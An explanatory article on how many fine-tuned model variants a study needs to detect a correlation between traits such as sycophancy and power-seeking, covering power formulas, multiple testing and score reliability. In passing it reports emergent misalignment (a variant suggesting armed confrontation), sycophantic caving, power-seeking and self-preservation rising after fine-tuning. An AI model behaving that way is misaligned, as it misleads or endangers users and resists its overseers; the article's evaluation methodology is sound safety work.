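# How many fine-tuned model variants are needed to detect a correlation between traits

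## What it means for two traits to correlate across fine-tuned variants

Language models differ in their traits, which are behavioural tendencies that show up across many conversations. Examples are sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user already believes) and power-seeking (taking more access or control than a task requires). Two traits correlate across a group of models if the models with more of one tend to have more of the other. To look for such correlations, researchers make many slightly different versions of a single model, score each version on both traits and compare the scores. A study with too few versions will probably miss a correlation that exists.

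If sycophancy and power-seeking correlate, a company that makes its chatbot more agreeable may unintentionally make it more power-seeking too. A high sycophancy score could also give testers an easy way to tell which models to check more closely for power-seeking.

### Variants and trait scores

A language model is a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a much smaller dataset, usually to make the model better at some task or to change how it responds. A fine-tuning run starts from a base model and produces a variant. (Elsewhere, "base model" often means only a model that has not yet had any training as an assistant.) The base model, data, method and settings of a run make up its recipe. The recipe does not include the training seed,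 a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data. Running the same recipe with different seeds produces similar but not identical variants.

Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers who need many variants often leave those weights unchanged and train a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of added weights.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects far from that of the fine-tuning data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), two variants of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the same sentence. The variant trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship," while the one trained on insecure code wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun." Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

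Researchers measure a trait with an evaluation, a fixed set of questions or scenarios. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) includes a sycophancy scenario in which a user presents a business with flawed economics and then mentions experience in a startup accelerator. A sycophantic model drops its criticism of the business because of the credentials instead of maintaining it. Simple software cannot grade answers like these, so many evaluations rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers against a written rubric. The judge typically receives the material to grade, the criteria and the scoring instructions (*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, 2026), and it returns a grade, for example from 0 to 100.

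A variant's trait score is the average grade over many of its answers. Some researchers use a rate instead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the share of coherent answers that score below 30 on a scale where 100 is best.

Judges make mistakes. Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 conversations that their judge had also graded on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge came within one point of the average human rating in 84% of cases, but it often identified different failings than people did. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that even advanced models are substantially noisy when checking answers against fine-grained rubrics. Averaging over many answers cancels much of the random error, but it doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. Reliability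 is the share of the variance in trait scores that reflects real differences between variants, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise).

### One point per variant

In a hypothetical study, a team wants to know whether sycophancy and power-seeking correlate across variants of one base model. It fine-tunes ten variants, each on a different kind of data, such as customer-service chats, medical questions or film reviews. It then asks every variant the same 200 sycophancy questions and the same 200 power-seeking questions. A judge grades the answers, and the team averages the grades for each trait, so each variant has two scores. On a chart with sycophancy on the horizontal axis and power-seeking on the vertical axis, each variant is one point.

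The team now has 4,000 judged answers but only ten observations, one for each variant. To add observations, it would need more variants, because asking more questions would only make the existing ten more precise.

| Model | Sycophancy | Power-seeking | Sycophancy minus average | Power-seeking minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 20 | | | |
| Variant A | 41 | 36 | −9 | 1 | −9 |
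| Variant B | 44 | 30 | −6 | −5 | 30 |
| Variant C | 46 | 39 | −4 | 4 | −16 |
| Variant D | 48 | 34 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Variant E | 49 | 41 | −1 | 6 | −6 |
| Variant F | 51 | 29 | 1 | −6 | −6 |
| Variant G | 52 | 38 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Variant H | 54 | 31 | 4 | −4 | −16 |
| Variant I | 56 | 35 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Variant J | 59 | 37 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Average or sum, variants only | 50 | 35 | | | 3 |

The usual measure of correlation is Pearson's coefficient, r. With x for sycophancy, y for power-seeking and a bar for the average over variants, the formula is

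r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The top line adds the products in the last column. A product is positive when a variant lies on the same side of the average for both traits, as variant B does, and negative when it lies on opposite sides, as variant H does. The bottom line scales the result so that r falls between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means all points lie on a rising straight line, −1 means they lie on a falling one, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. Here the products nearly cancel, so r = 3 / √(276 × 144), or about 0.02.

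Pearson's r is sensitive to extreme points, which fine-tuning sometimes produces. If variant J had gone badly wrong in training and scored 95 on sycophancy and 90 on power-seeking, with the other nine variants unchanged, r would jump from 0.02 to 0.92. Spearman's coefficient is less sensitive because it replaces each score with its rank, from 1 for the lowest to 10 for the highest, and computes Pearson's r on the ranks. It is also 0.02 for the table as it stands, but would rise only to 0.20 with J's extreme scores. However, ranks discard the distances between scores, and a variant that really is extreme on both traits may be the most interesting one in the study. Reporting both coefficients, with the chart, lets readers see whether the result depends on one variant.

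A correlation across responses may not hold across models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, reports a correlation of 0.40 between penalty scores for sycophancy and untruthfulness over 8,830 individual judged responses. This does not show that the more sycophantic of two models is also the less truthful one. Part of the correlation may also come from the judge, as the paper notes, because a single call produced both scores. Using separate calls for each trait reduces this risk, and using separate questions reduces it further.

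### A shared rise is not a correlation

Every variant in the table scores higher than the base model on both traits, by an average of 20 points on sycophancy and 15 on power-seeking. The correlation between the two traits across variants is nevertheless practically zero. For example, variant F is more sycophantic than variant A but much less power-seeking.

The averages don't affect r, because the formula subtracts them at the start. Reassigning the same ten power-seeking scores in ascending order, so that A gets 29, B gets 30 and J gets 41, leaves both averages the same but changes r to 0.99. Fine-tuning might also leave both averages unchanged while the variants spread out along a line.

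A shared rise can produce a false correlation if the analysis mixes groups with different averages. If the team adds the base model to its chart as an eleventh point, r climbs from 0.02 to 0.58, because the base model scores far lower than the other ten on both traits. Pooling variants from several groups, such as several datasets, can have the same effect. One remedy is to subtract each group's average before computing the correlation, as Domingues and colleagues did for each of their fine-tuning datasets.

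Training often shifts many traits together. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models that had the same amount of training. For one of them, 5% of the training data consisted of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. That model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment and related behaviour. The researchers also scored 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and computed Spearman's coefficient for each pair of evaluations. The average was only 0.107, so a model's rank on one evaluation was a poor guide to its rank on another. These weak correlations could not have been predicted from the broad improvement in the first comparison. However, the two findings come from different sets of models, and the 13 were separate products, several of them generations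 apart, rather than variants of one base model.

Personality psychologists also distinguish average changes in two traits from a correlation between those changes across people. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* cites a meta-analysis of 92 long-term studies, which found that conscientiousness and emotional stability both increase on average through midlife. Those averages don't show whether the people who gain most in conscientiousness also gain most in emotional stability.

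The distinction also separates the two practical uses of a correlation. A tester who wants to use sycophancy as a warning sign of power-seeking needs the correlation itself, which indicates whether the more sycophantic of two variants is also likely to be the more power-seeking. A developer worried about side effects needs to know how training that increases sycophancy affects power-seeking. The direct test for such a side effect, which researchers call spillover, is to train towards one trait and measure the other. The results vary by trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) found that training models to claim sentience made them more inclined to preserve themselves. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), by contrast, fine-tuning on sycophantic data tended to make models more aware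 that they were being evaluated, but measures of misalignment rose by less than five percentage points.

If recipes raise sycophancy by different amounts and spillover raises power-seeking in proportion, the two traits will correlate across variants. They will also correlate if some recipes weaken the base model's safety training more than others and both traits rise as a result. A correlation is therefore good evidence that one trait can be used to predict the other, but it only weakly suggests that changing one would change the other.

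A correlation between traits also holds only for the kind of models in the sample. Petrova and Burden found that most of 37 behaviours rose and fell together across 24 released models from nine providers, with self-preservation the notable exception. Those models differ in developer, size and probably the amount of safety training, and any of these differences could affect many behaviours at once. Variants of one base model share all three, so their traits may correlate less strongly or in a different pattern.

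### Significance and power

Suppose the true correlation between sycophancy and power-seeking in the invented study is 0.3. The true correlation is the one we would find if we scored the whole population of variants without error. The population here is every variant that recipes of this sort could produce. A correlation of 0.3 is a loose tendency. A variant one standard deviation above average on sycophancy will be, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average on power-seeking. With the spreads in the table, 5.5 extra points of sycophancy go with about 1.2 extra points of power-seeking. If the scores follow a bell curve and we pick two variants at random, the more sycophantic one will also be the more power-seeking one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated.

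The team does not know any of this. It has only the observed correlation, r, which changes from one batch of trained variants to the next. If the team repeated its study many times with ten new variants and perfect measurement, 95% of the results would lie between about −0.4 and 0.8. Roughly one batch in five would give 0.02 or lower, so the table could easily have come from a population in which the traits do correlate.

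A significance test compares the observed correlation with what chance alone would produce. For example, the team can shuffle the power-seeking scores randomly among the variants, which breaks any real link between the traits, and compute r again. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large r tends to get by chance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an r at least as far from zero as the original, researchers by convention call the result statistically significant.

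Jagadeesh and colleagues used 10,000 shuffles to check their average correlation of 0.107. In 95% of the shuffles, the average fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the correlation was significant even though it was weak. Significance is evidence that a correlation exists, and even a tiny correlation can be significant in a large enough dataset. Their 0.107 was an average over hundreds of pairs of evaluations, which fluctuates much less than the r of a single pair.

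The test can give a false positive, which is a significant result for two unrelated traits, or a false negative, which is a non-significant result for two traits that do correlate. With the 5% threshold, about one in twenty studies of unrelated traits gives a false positive, whether the study has ten variants or a thousand. False negatives become less likely as the number of variants grows. With ten variants, r has to reach about 0.63 in either direction to be significant. When the true correlation is 0.3, a ten-variant study finds a significant result only about 13% of the time, and when it does, its r is at least twice the size of the true value.

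That 13% is the study's power, the probability that the study finds a statistically significant correlation when one of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which still leaves a 20% chance of missing the correlation.

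## Sample sizes for small, medium and large correlations

With ten variants, the invented study had a 13% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 85 variants. This number is calculated from the size of the true correlation, the significance threshold and the desired power. The formula assumes that trait scores contain no measurement error and that the variants are independent. Real studies rarely meet either condition, so they usually need more variants than the formula gives.

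### Deriving the formula

The observed correlation, r, varies less between batches of variants when the true correlation, ρ, is stronger. The standard deviation of r is roughly (1 − ρ²)/√n, where n is the number of variants. With 100 variants, it is 0.10 if the traits are uncorrelated and 0.02 if ρ is 0.9. When ρ is near 1, the variation is also lopsided, because r can fall well below ρ but can't rise past 1.

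In 1915 the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced a transformation that largely removes both complications:

atanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The function atanh, short for inverse hyperbolic tangent, is built into spreadsheets. It barely changes small correlations (0.1 becomes 0.1003) but stretches large ones (0.9 becomes 1.47). Near any r, it stretches small differences by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), which cancels the 1 − ρ² in the standard deviation of r. The transformed correlation therefore follows an approximate bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. Using n − 3 instead of n improves the approximation in small samples.

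If two traits are unrelated, the transformed correlations centre on zero, and chance takes them more than 1.96 standard deviations away from it 5% of the time. A positive correlation is therefore significant if atanh(r) exceeds 1.96/√(n − 3). If the true correlation is ρ, the transformed correlations centre on atanh(ρ) instead. In a bell curve, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. For 80% power, the significance threshold has to sit at that point, which means

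atanh(ρ) = (1.96 + 0.84) / √(n − 3)

Solving for n gives

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(ρ)]² + 3

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84. For a stricter significance threshold of 1%, 2.58 replaces 1.96.

For example, when ρ = 0.3, the ratio (1 + 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) is 1.857, its natural logarithm is 0.619, and half of that is 0.3095. Dividing 2.80 by 0.3095 gives 9.05, which squares to 81.9. Adding 3 gives 84.9, which rounds up to 85 variants.

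| True correlation | Cohen's label | How often the more sycophantic of two variants is also the more power-seeking | Variants for 80% power | Variants for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | small | 53% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 0.3 | medium | 60% | 85 | 113 |
| 0.5 | large | 67% | 30 | 38 |
| 0.7 | none | 75% | 14 | 17 |

The number of variants needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the correlation, so detecting a correlation one third as large takes about nine times as many. Going from 80% to 90% power requires about a third more variants. The increase is smaller for the strongest correlations because the fixed 3 in the sample-size formula is a larger part of the total.

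Other methods of calculation give nearly the same numbers. Jacob Cohen's *A Power Primer* (1992) lists 783, 85 and 28 for the first three rows at 80% power. The formula's 30 is 29.01 rounded up. One observation makes little difference to power. In a worked example from *Sample Size for Pearson's Correlation*, a manual page for the statistics program StatsDirect, 47 pairs of measurements give 80.2% power for a correlation of 0.4, and 46 give 79.3%. Larger disagreements are a sign of an error. *Simplified Tools for Sample Size Determination for Correlation Coefficient Inference*, by May, Ketchum and Looney, reports that an online calculator gave 40 for the same question.

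### Where the labels come from

Cohen's values for small, medium and large correlations are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which he fixed in 1977 after some early adjustments. He needed definitions of small, medium and large effects to judge how much power published studies had. His 1962 survey of one psychology journal, described in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* (Cohen, 1988), found that the average power to detect a medium effect was 48%.

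In *A Power Primer*, Cohen says he meant a medium effect to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer. He meant a small effect to be noticeably smaller but not trivial, and a large effect to be as far above medium as small is below it. He says he chose the values subjectively, and they are conventions for researchers who have no better basis for choosing an effect size.

Typical correlations differ greatly between fields. *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013) cites a summary of 322 meta-analyses in personality and social psychology, in which the average published effect was equivalent to a correlation of 0.21 and only about 5% of effects exceeded 0.50. Correlations between capability benchmarks for language models are much higher. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.79 between twelve of these benchmarks,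 so a "large" correlation of 0.5 would be unusually weak there. For alignment evaluations, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.107 across OpenAI models, which is close to Cohen's "small".

Correll, Mellinger and colleagues (2020), in *Avoid Cohen's 'Small', 'Medium', and 'Large' for Power Analysis*, advise against planning studies around these labels. A better starting point is the smallest correlation that would change a decision. Suppose a tester uses sycophancy scores to choose which of two variants to examine for power-seeking. With a correlation of 0.1, the tester picks the more power-seeking variant 53% of the time, so a study of 783 variants to detect that correlation would be a poor use of money. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 67%, which may be worth having if the sycophancy test is cheap. A weaker correlation could matter to a developer worried about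 side effects if the linked behaviour is dangerous enough.

### What a given number of variants can detect

Often the budget fixes the number of variants, and the team wants to know what it can detect with them. Turning the formula around gives the minimum detectable correlation, the smallest true correlation that a study detects with 80% power:

minimum detectable correlation = tanh[2.80 / √(n − 3)]

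Here tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, reverses Fisher's transformation.

| Variants | Smallest observed correlation that is significant | Minimum detectable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 24 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The minimum detectable correlation is always larger than the smallest significant one. If the true correlation were exactly at the significance threshold, about half of all studies would estimate a smaller correlation by chance, so power would be only about 50%.

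A study with eight variants can reliably detect only a correlation so strong that one trait nearly determines the other. With 24, it can detect a large correlation by Cohen's standards but will usually miss a medium one. Detecting a medium correlation takes around 85 to 100 variants, and detecting a small one takes at least several hundred.

A non-significant result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that two traits are unrelated. Cohen describes a review of 54 psychology articles from 1984, seven of which treated a non-significant result as confirmation that there was no effect. The median power of those tests to detect a medium effect was 25%. A study with 24 variants has similar power, about 30%, to detect a correlation of 0.3.

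To show that two traits are practically unrelated, a study has to rule out correlations large enough to matter. If the observed correlation is exactly zero, 97 variants are enough to keep the 95% confidence interval within ±0.2, and 385 are enough to keep it within ±0.1.

### Why small studies exaggerate

A study with ten variants detects a true correlation of 0.3 only when chance inflates the observed correlation to at least twice that size. Adding variants reduces this exaggeration.

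The next table gives the average significant result at several sample sizes when the true correlation is 0.3. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of exactly 0.3.

| Variants | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant result | Interval around an observed 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0.72 | −0.41 to 0.78 |
| 24 | 30% | 0.51 | −0.12 to 0.63 |
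| 50 | 57% | 0.39 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| 85 | 80% | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.48 |
| 250 | over 99% | 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.41 |

The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results. The average r across all studies, significant or not, is very close to the true value even with ten variants. But researchers tend to publish, and readers tend to remember, the significant results, which in small samples are overestimates. With 250 variants, nearly every study is significant, so this selection barely changes the average.

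An exaggerated correlation also leads researchers to make the next study too small. A team that found 0.72 with ten variants might put that value into the formula and conclude that 13 variants are enough for a replication. If the true correlation is 0.3, the replication has about 17% power and will probably miss it. The team may then decide that the first result was a fluke, even though the traits do correlate.

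Trained researchers misjudge this too. Cohen recounts work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that most psychologists expect even small samples to mirror the population. They also expect a barely significant result to be significant again in a replication half the size. Even if the true correlation equals the one observed, a replication of the same size is significant only half the time, and one half the size about 28% of the time.

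Reporting every correlation with its confidence interval, significant or not, removes the selection for significant results. It also lets later researchers combine several small studies into an estimate that isn't inflated.

### Estimating how strong the correlation is

A significant result only shows that a correlation is probably not zero. To judge whether sycophancy is a useful warning sign, a tester needs to estimate the size of the correlation, which takes more variants.

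The 95% confidence interval is calculated by transforming r, adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and transforming the two results back. With 85 variants and an observed correlation of 0.3, the transformed value is 0.3095 and the margin is 0.2164. This gives endpoints of 0.093 and 0.526, which transform back to correlations of 0.09 and 0.48. So with the sample size that the power formula recommends for a medium correlation, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation that is small or nearly large.

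May and colleagues give a more extreme example. If the true correlation is 0.9, six observations are enough for 80% power. If the observed correlation is also 0.9, it is significant, but its confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 0.99. They recommend choosing the sample size based on the width of the interval instead of power. For an observed correlation of 0.3, an interval from about 0.2 to 0.4 requires around 320 variants. Halving that width requires about four times as many, close to 1,300.

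They also suggest testing against a value other than zero. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, and the tester will adopt the sycophancy test only if the correlation is clearly above 0.3. The formula still works if the difference between the two transformed correlations, 0.549 − 0.310, replaces atanh(ρ). It gives 140 variants, compared with 30 for showing that the correlation isn't zero.

Comparing correlations between base models requires even more variants. According to Cohen's tables, a study needs 177 variants of each base model to detect a difference such as a correlation of 0.20 in one and 0.46 in the other.

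#### The simulations behind "250"

Many psychologists know a single sample size for correlations, 250, which comes from Schönbrodt and Perugini. They had noticed how much correlations change as data come in. In one of their online studies, the correlation between two questionnaire scales was 0.69 after 20 participants and 0.26 after 274, and both values were highly significant.

To find out when r stops drifting, they simulated a population of a million cases with a known correlation. They drew 100,000 samples of 1,000 cases each and recalculated r after every added case, starting from the twentieth. For each sample, they recorded the point of stability, the sample size after which r stayed within a corridor of acceptable error around the true value, for example ±0.1. They repeated this for true correlations from 0.1 to 0.7.

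"At What Sample Size Do Correlations Stabilize?" reports simulations in which a correlation counts as stable once it stays within a set margin of its true value as cases are added. For a true correlation of 0.3 and a margin of ±0.1, 80% of the samples were stable by 212 cases and 95% by 403. Stronger correlations stabilised sooner, with 80% of samples stable by 65 cases at a correlation of 0.7. Widening the margin to ±0.2 reduced the 80% figure for a correlation of 0.3 from 212 cases to 51. The typical correlation in the paper's field is about 0.21, which takes 238 cases, so the paper recommends samples approaching 250 and says that going below 150 is rarely justified.

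The published code contained a bug. The corridor should have had a fixed width on Fisher's transformed scale, but a misplaced parenthesis skipped the transformation and left the width fixed in plain r. Schönbrodt's corrected code, *corEvol*, can use either scale. On the transformed scale, about 260 cases are needed whatever the true correlation. Schönbrodt and his coauthor argued in their 2018 correction that plain r is the better choice, so the original table stands. Titz's *fastpos*, a much faster program for the same simulation, closely reproduces that table, giving 213 cases instead of 212 for a correlation of 0.3.

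The advice doesn't transfer directly to fine-tuned variants, because it depends on a typical correlation in personality research and nobody knows the typical correlation between traits of variants. The definition of stability is also stricter than most model studies need. It requires r to stay in the corridor at every later sample size, which matters to a researcher who checks the result as participants arrive and might stop at any time. A team that trains a fixed number of variants and calculates r once only needs the estimate to be close at that sample size. By Fisher's approximation, about 140 variants give an 80% chance that r is within 0.1 of a true correlation of 0.3, and 212 variants give an 89% chance.

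### Testing many pairs of traits

So far the team has tested a single pair of traits, but many studies score a long list and look for correlations among all of them. With 24 traits there are 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. If none of the traits were related, a 5% threshold would still produce about 14 significant correlations on average.

With 24 variants and 276 pairs of unrelated traits, there is about an even chance that the largest correlation exceeds 0.59 in absolute value. A report that lists only its strongest pairs could therefore show large correlations even if it measured only noise.

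The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 276 pairs then needs a p-value below 0.05/276, or about 0.00018, and the chance of any false positive in the study is at most 5%. In the formula, 3.74 replaces 1.96, and the number of variants needed to detect a correlation of 0.3 rises from 85 to 223, which is only 2.6 times as many variants for 276 times as many tests.

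Cohen recommends a threshold of 1% per test for studies with several hypotheses, which would require 125 variants. That threshold is reasonable for a few pairs, but with 276 unrelated pairs it would still give nearly three false positives on average.

False-discovery control is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, usually to 5%. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, uses the p-value of each pair, which is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the two traits were unrelated. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/276 of 0.05, the second with 2/276 of 0.05, and so on. The last pair whose p-value is below its limit counts as significant, as do all pairs before it.

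The threshold therefore depends on how many real correlations there are. If 69 of the 276 pairs are significant, the effective threshold is 0.0125, and about 3 of the 69 are likely to be false positives. If only one pair is significant, the threshold is the same as Bonferroni's.

| Analysis | Effective threshold for each pair | Variants for a correlation of 0.3 at 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, chosen in advance | 0.05 | 85 |
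| One trait against 23 others, Bonferroni | 0.0022 | 163 |
| All 276 pairs, Bonferroni | 0.00018 | 223 |
| All 276 pairs, false-discovery control, 138 significant | 0.025 | 103 |
| All 276 pairs, false-discovery control, 69 significant | 0.0125 | 120 |
| All 276 pairs, false-discovery control, 28 significant | 0.0051 | 142 |

False-discovery control suits a first survey whose findings other researchers will check. Bonferroni is safer if someone will act on a single pair, for example by dropping a power-seeking test because sycophancy seems to predict power-seeking. A team that cares about only one pair can avoid most of the extra variants Bonferroni requires by naming that pair before looking at the data, and can still report the other 275 as exploratory.

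Bonferroni is stricter than necessary if the tests overlap. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) faced this problem in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, which compares published methods for measuring how persuasive language models are. They tried eighteen groupings of the methods, many of them similar, to see which best explained where the methods agreed. They used the Westfall–Young procedure, which applies each random shuffle to all the tests at once. A team testing sycophancy against 23 other traits could do the same by shuffling the sycophancy scores among the variants, leaving the other scores in place, and recording the largest of the 23 correlations in each shuffle. The threshold for all 23 tests is the value that this largest correlation exceeds in only 5% of shuffles. If several of the other traits are near-duplicates, this threshold will be lower than Bonferroni's.

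### Rules of thumb from benchmark research

Some rules of thumb for the number of models come from research comparing AI benchmarks. The problem is similar because researchers want to know whether two benchmarks rank models in the same order, and each model gives them one observation.

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, recommend at least ten models and preferably more. They analysed several dozen benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. They found that agreement depended heavily on which models were included, and with small sets of models its standard deviation approached 0.25. For a true coefficient of 0.7, the approximation given by May and colleagues implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.24 with six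 models and 0.14 with ten, so a minimum of ten does exclude the worst cases.

Ten models are enough to detect a Pearson correlation of 0.79 with 80% power. This is adequate for capability benchmarks, which agree strongly with each other. In a comparison of seven popular benchmarks by Perlitz and colleagues, the median Kendall coefficient was 0.75. Pearson's coefficient tends to be higher for the same data, and their fitted line gives an equivalent of about 0.85. But ten models still give only a rough estimate of how strong the agreement is, since an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.95.

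The rule is much less suitable for traits of fine-tuned variants, where correlations may be far weaker. Perlitz and colleagues also recommend choosing models of different sizes and designs. They found lower agreement among models of similar quality, and variants of one base model may well be similar in quality.

Dementaviciute and colleagues cited the ten-model rule and used fifteen models. They calculated a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation near zero and concluded that they could tell strong agreement from little or none. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a minimum detectable correlation of 0.67 for fifteen models. The persuasion methods agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.25. To detect a correlation of that size between two particular methods, they would have needed about 124 models.

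*RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of whether AI can predict the effects of changes in a company, used twelve models to check whether benchmark scores ranked them in the same order as predictions about 33 real changes. The criteria for agreement were set before the benchmark was run, and one of them was an estimated rank correlation of at least 0.6. The estimate was 0.92, with a lower 95% limit of 0.50. Twelve models were enough to show that the rankings agree, but the data are also compatible with a correlation below 0.6.

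Zhu used a stricter rule in a study of a public leaderboard, leaving out any benchmark with scores for fewer than 60 models. A sample of 60 models is enough to detect a correlation of 0.35. Every pair of the remaining benchmarks had over 100 models in common, and Zhu gives this overlap as the reason for the cutoff, because it keeps the standard error of each correlation below about 0.1. This matches the formula, which gives 0.10 for 100 models and 0.13 for 60. With 100 models, the minimum detectable correlation is 0.28, so this overlap is the only sample size discussed here that is large enough to detect a medium correlation. However, many of the leaderboard's entries are the same model at different reasoning settings, and related entries carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

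### Skewed scores and rank correlations

Fisher's formula assumes that both sets of scores follow a bell curve, but trait scores often won't. If most variants almost never seek power and a few do so often, the scores pile up near zero with a long tail to the right. Zhu found this pattern in several benchmarks that were too hard for most models.

Moderate skew makes little difference to the sample size needed. Schönbrodt and Perugini repeated their simulation with distributions shaped like those of four real datasets, and the point of stability rose by a median of 1.7%. They didn't test extreme distributions, such as that of a trait that only three in 100 variants show. That trait's correlation with anything else depends almost entirely on those three variants, so the effective sample size is much smaller than 100.

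Spearman's rank correlation limits the influence of the tail. If the scores follow a bell curve, Spearman's coefficient is slightly smaller than Pearson's, and detecting a Pearson correlation of 0.3 by ranks takes about 93 variants instead of 85. With heavy tails, Spearman's can need fewer variants than Pearson's. Ranking doesn't help if most variants score zero, because tied variants have no order.

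For traits measured as rates, another option is to replace each rate p with its logit, ln[p/(1 − p)], which spreads out values near 0 and 1. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no logit, so the analyst must first add a small constant to the counts. Zhu used both ranks and logits to check that the main result didn't depend on the skew. If a pilot study shows badly skewed scores, the team can estimate power by simulation. They generate thousands of artificial datasets whose scores have the same shape and a known correlation, run the planned test on each, and count how often the result is significant.

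## How unreliable trait scores raise the number of variants

The figure of 85 variants for a true correlation of 0.3 holds only if every trait score is exact. Real scores contain error because each variant answers a limited number of questions, may answer the same question differently next time, and is graded by a judge that makes mistakes. Independent errors in the two scores pull the observed correlation towards zero, so a study needs more variants to detect it. If both traits are measured with a reliability of 0.7, the study needs 176 variants instead of 85. Errors that affect both scores at once can instead produce a correlation between unrelated traits.

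### The attenuation formula

The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the idea of reliability in a 1904 paper, while he was still a graduate student, according to a biographical article from the Personality Project. Nimon, Zientek and Henson (2012), in *The assumption of a reliable instrument and other pitfalls to avoid*, describe the model behind it:

observed score = true value + error

The true value of a variant's trait score is the average grade the variant would get over an unlimited number of similar questions, with new answers and new grading each time. A judge that is equally harsh to all variants lowers every score by the same amount, which doesn't affect correlations.

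Let x be the sycophancy score and y the power-seeking score. Spearman assumed that the errors are independent of the true values and of each other. The variances then add up:

Var(x) = Var(true x) + Var(error x)

The reliability of x, written Rₓ, is Var(true x) / Var(x).

On average, independent errors don't change the covariance (the mean product of the two scores' deviations from average), because they raise some products and lower others. They do increase the standard deviations by which the formula for r divides it, so the correlation shrinks. The true values have a covariance of ρ√[Var(true x) × Var(true y)], and dividing this by √[Var(x) × Var(y)] gives Spearman's attenuation formula:

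expected observed correlation = ρ × √(Rₓ × Rᵧ)

If both reliabilities are 0.7, a true correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.21 on average, and even a perfect correlation becomes 0.7.

The effect also appears in real data. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* took psychological tasks with enough data for high reliability and discarded some of the data at random, 1,000 times for each of several reliability levels. The average correlation between tasks fell as reliability fell.

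Adding variants makes r vary less, but it still varies around the attenuated value rather than the true correlation. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* includes this warning alongside its proof of the formula. More variants can still make the weakened correlation significant.

### How many more variants a study needs

The team accounts for unreliable scores by using the attenuated correlation in the sample-size formula instead of the true correlation. The table lists the number of variants needed for 80% power.

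| Reliability of both scores | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.3 | Variants for a true correlation of 0.1 | Variants for 0.3 | Variants for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 783 | 85 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 967 | 106 | 37 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 1,600 | 176 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 3,138 | 347 | 124 |

The required number of variants is roughly proportional to 1/(Rₓ × Rᵧ), where Rₓ and Rᵧ are the reliabilities of the two trait scores. If both reliabilities are 0.7, their product is 0.49, so the study needs about twice as many variants as it would with perfectly reliable scores. If both are 0.5, it needs about four times as many. A very reliable score for one trait doesn't make up for an unreliable score for the other. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the study needs 192 variants, which is more than it needs when both are 0.7.

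Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, made the same calculation for psychology experiments. If both measures have a reliability of 0.6, which is "good" by some common guidelines, the sample needed to detect a true correlation of 0.3 rises from 84 people to 239. They write that published power calculations very rarely take reliability into account.

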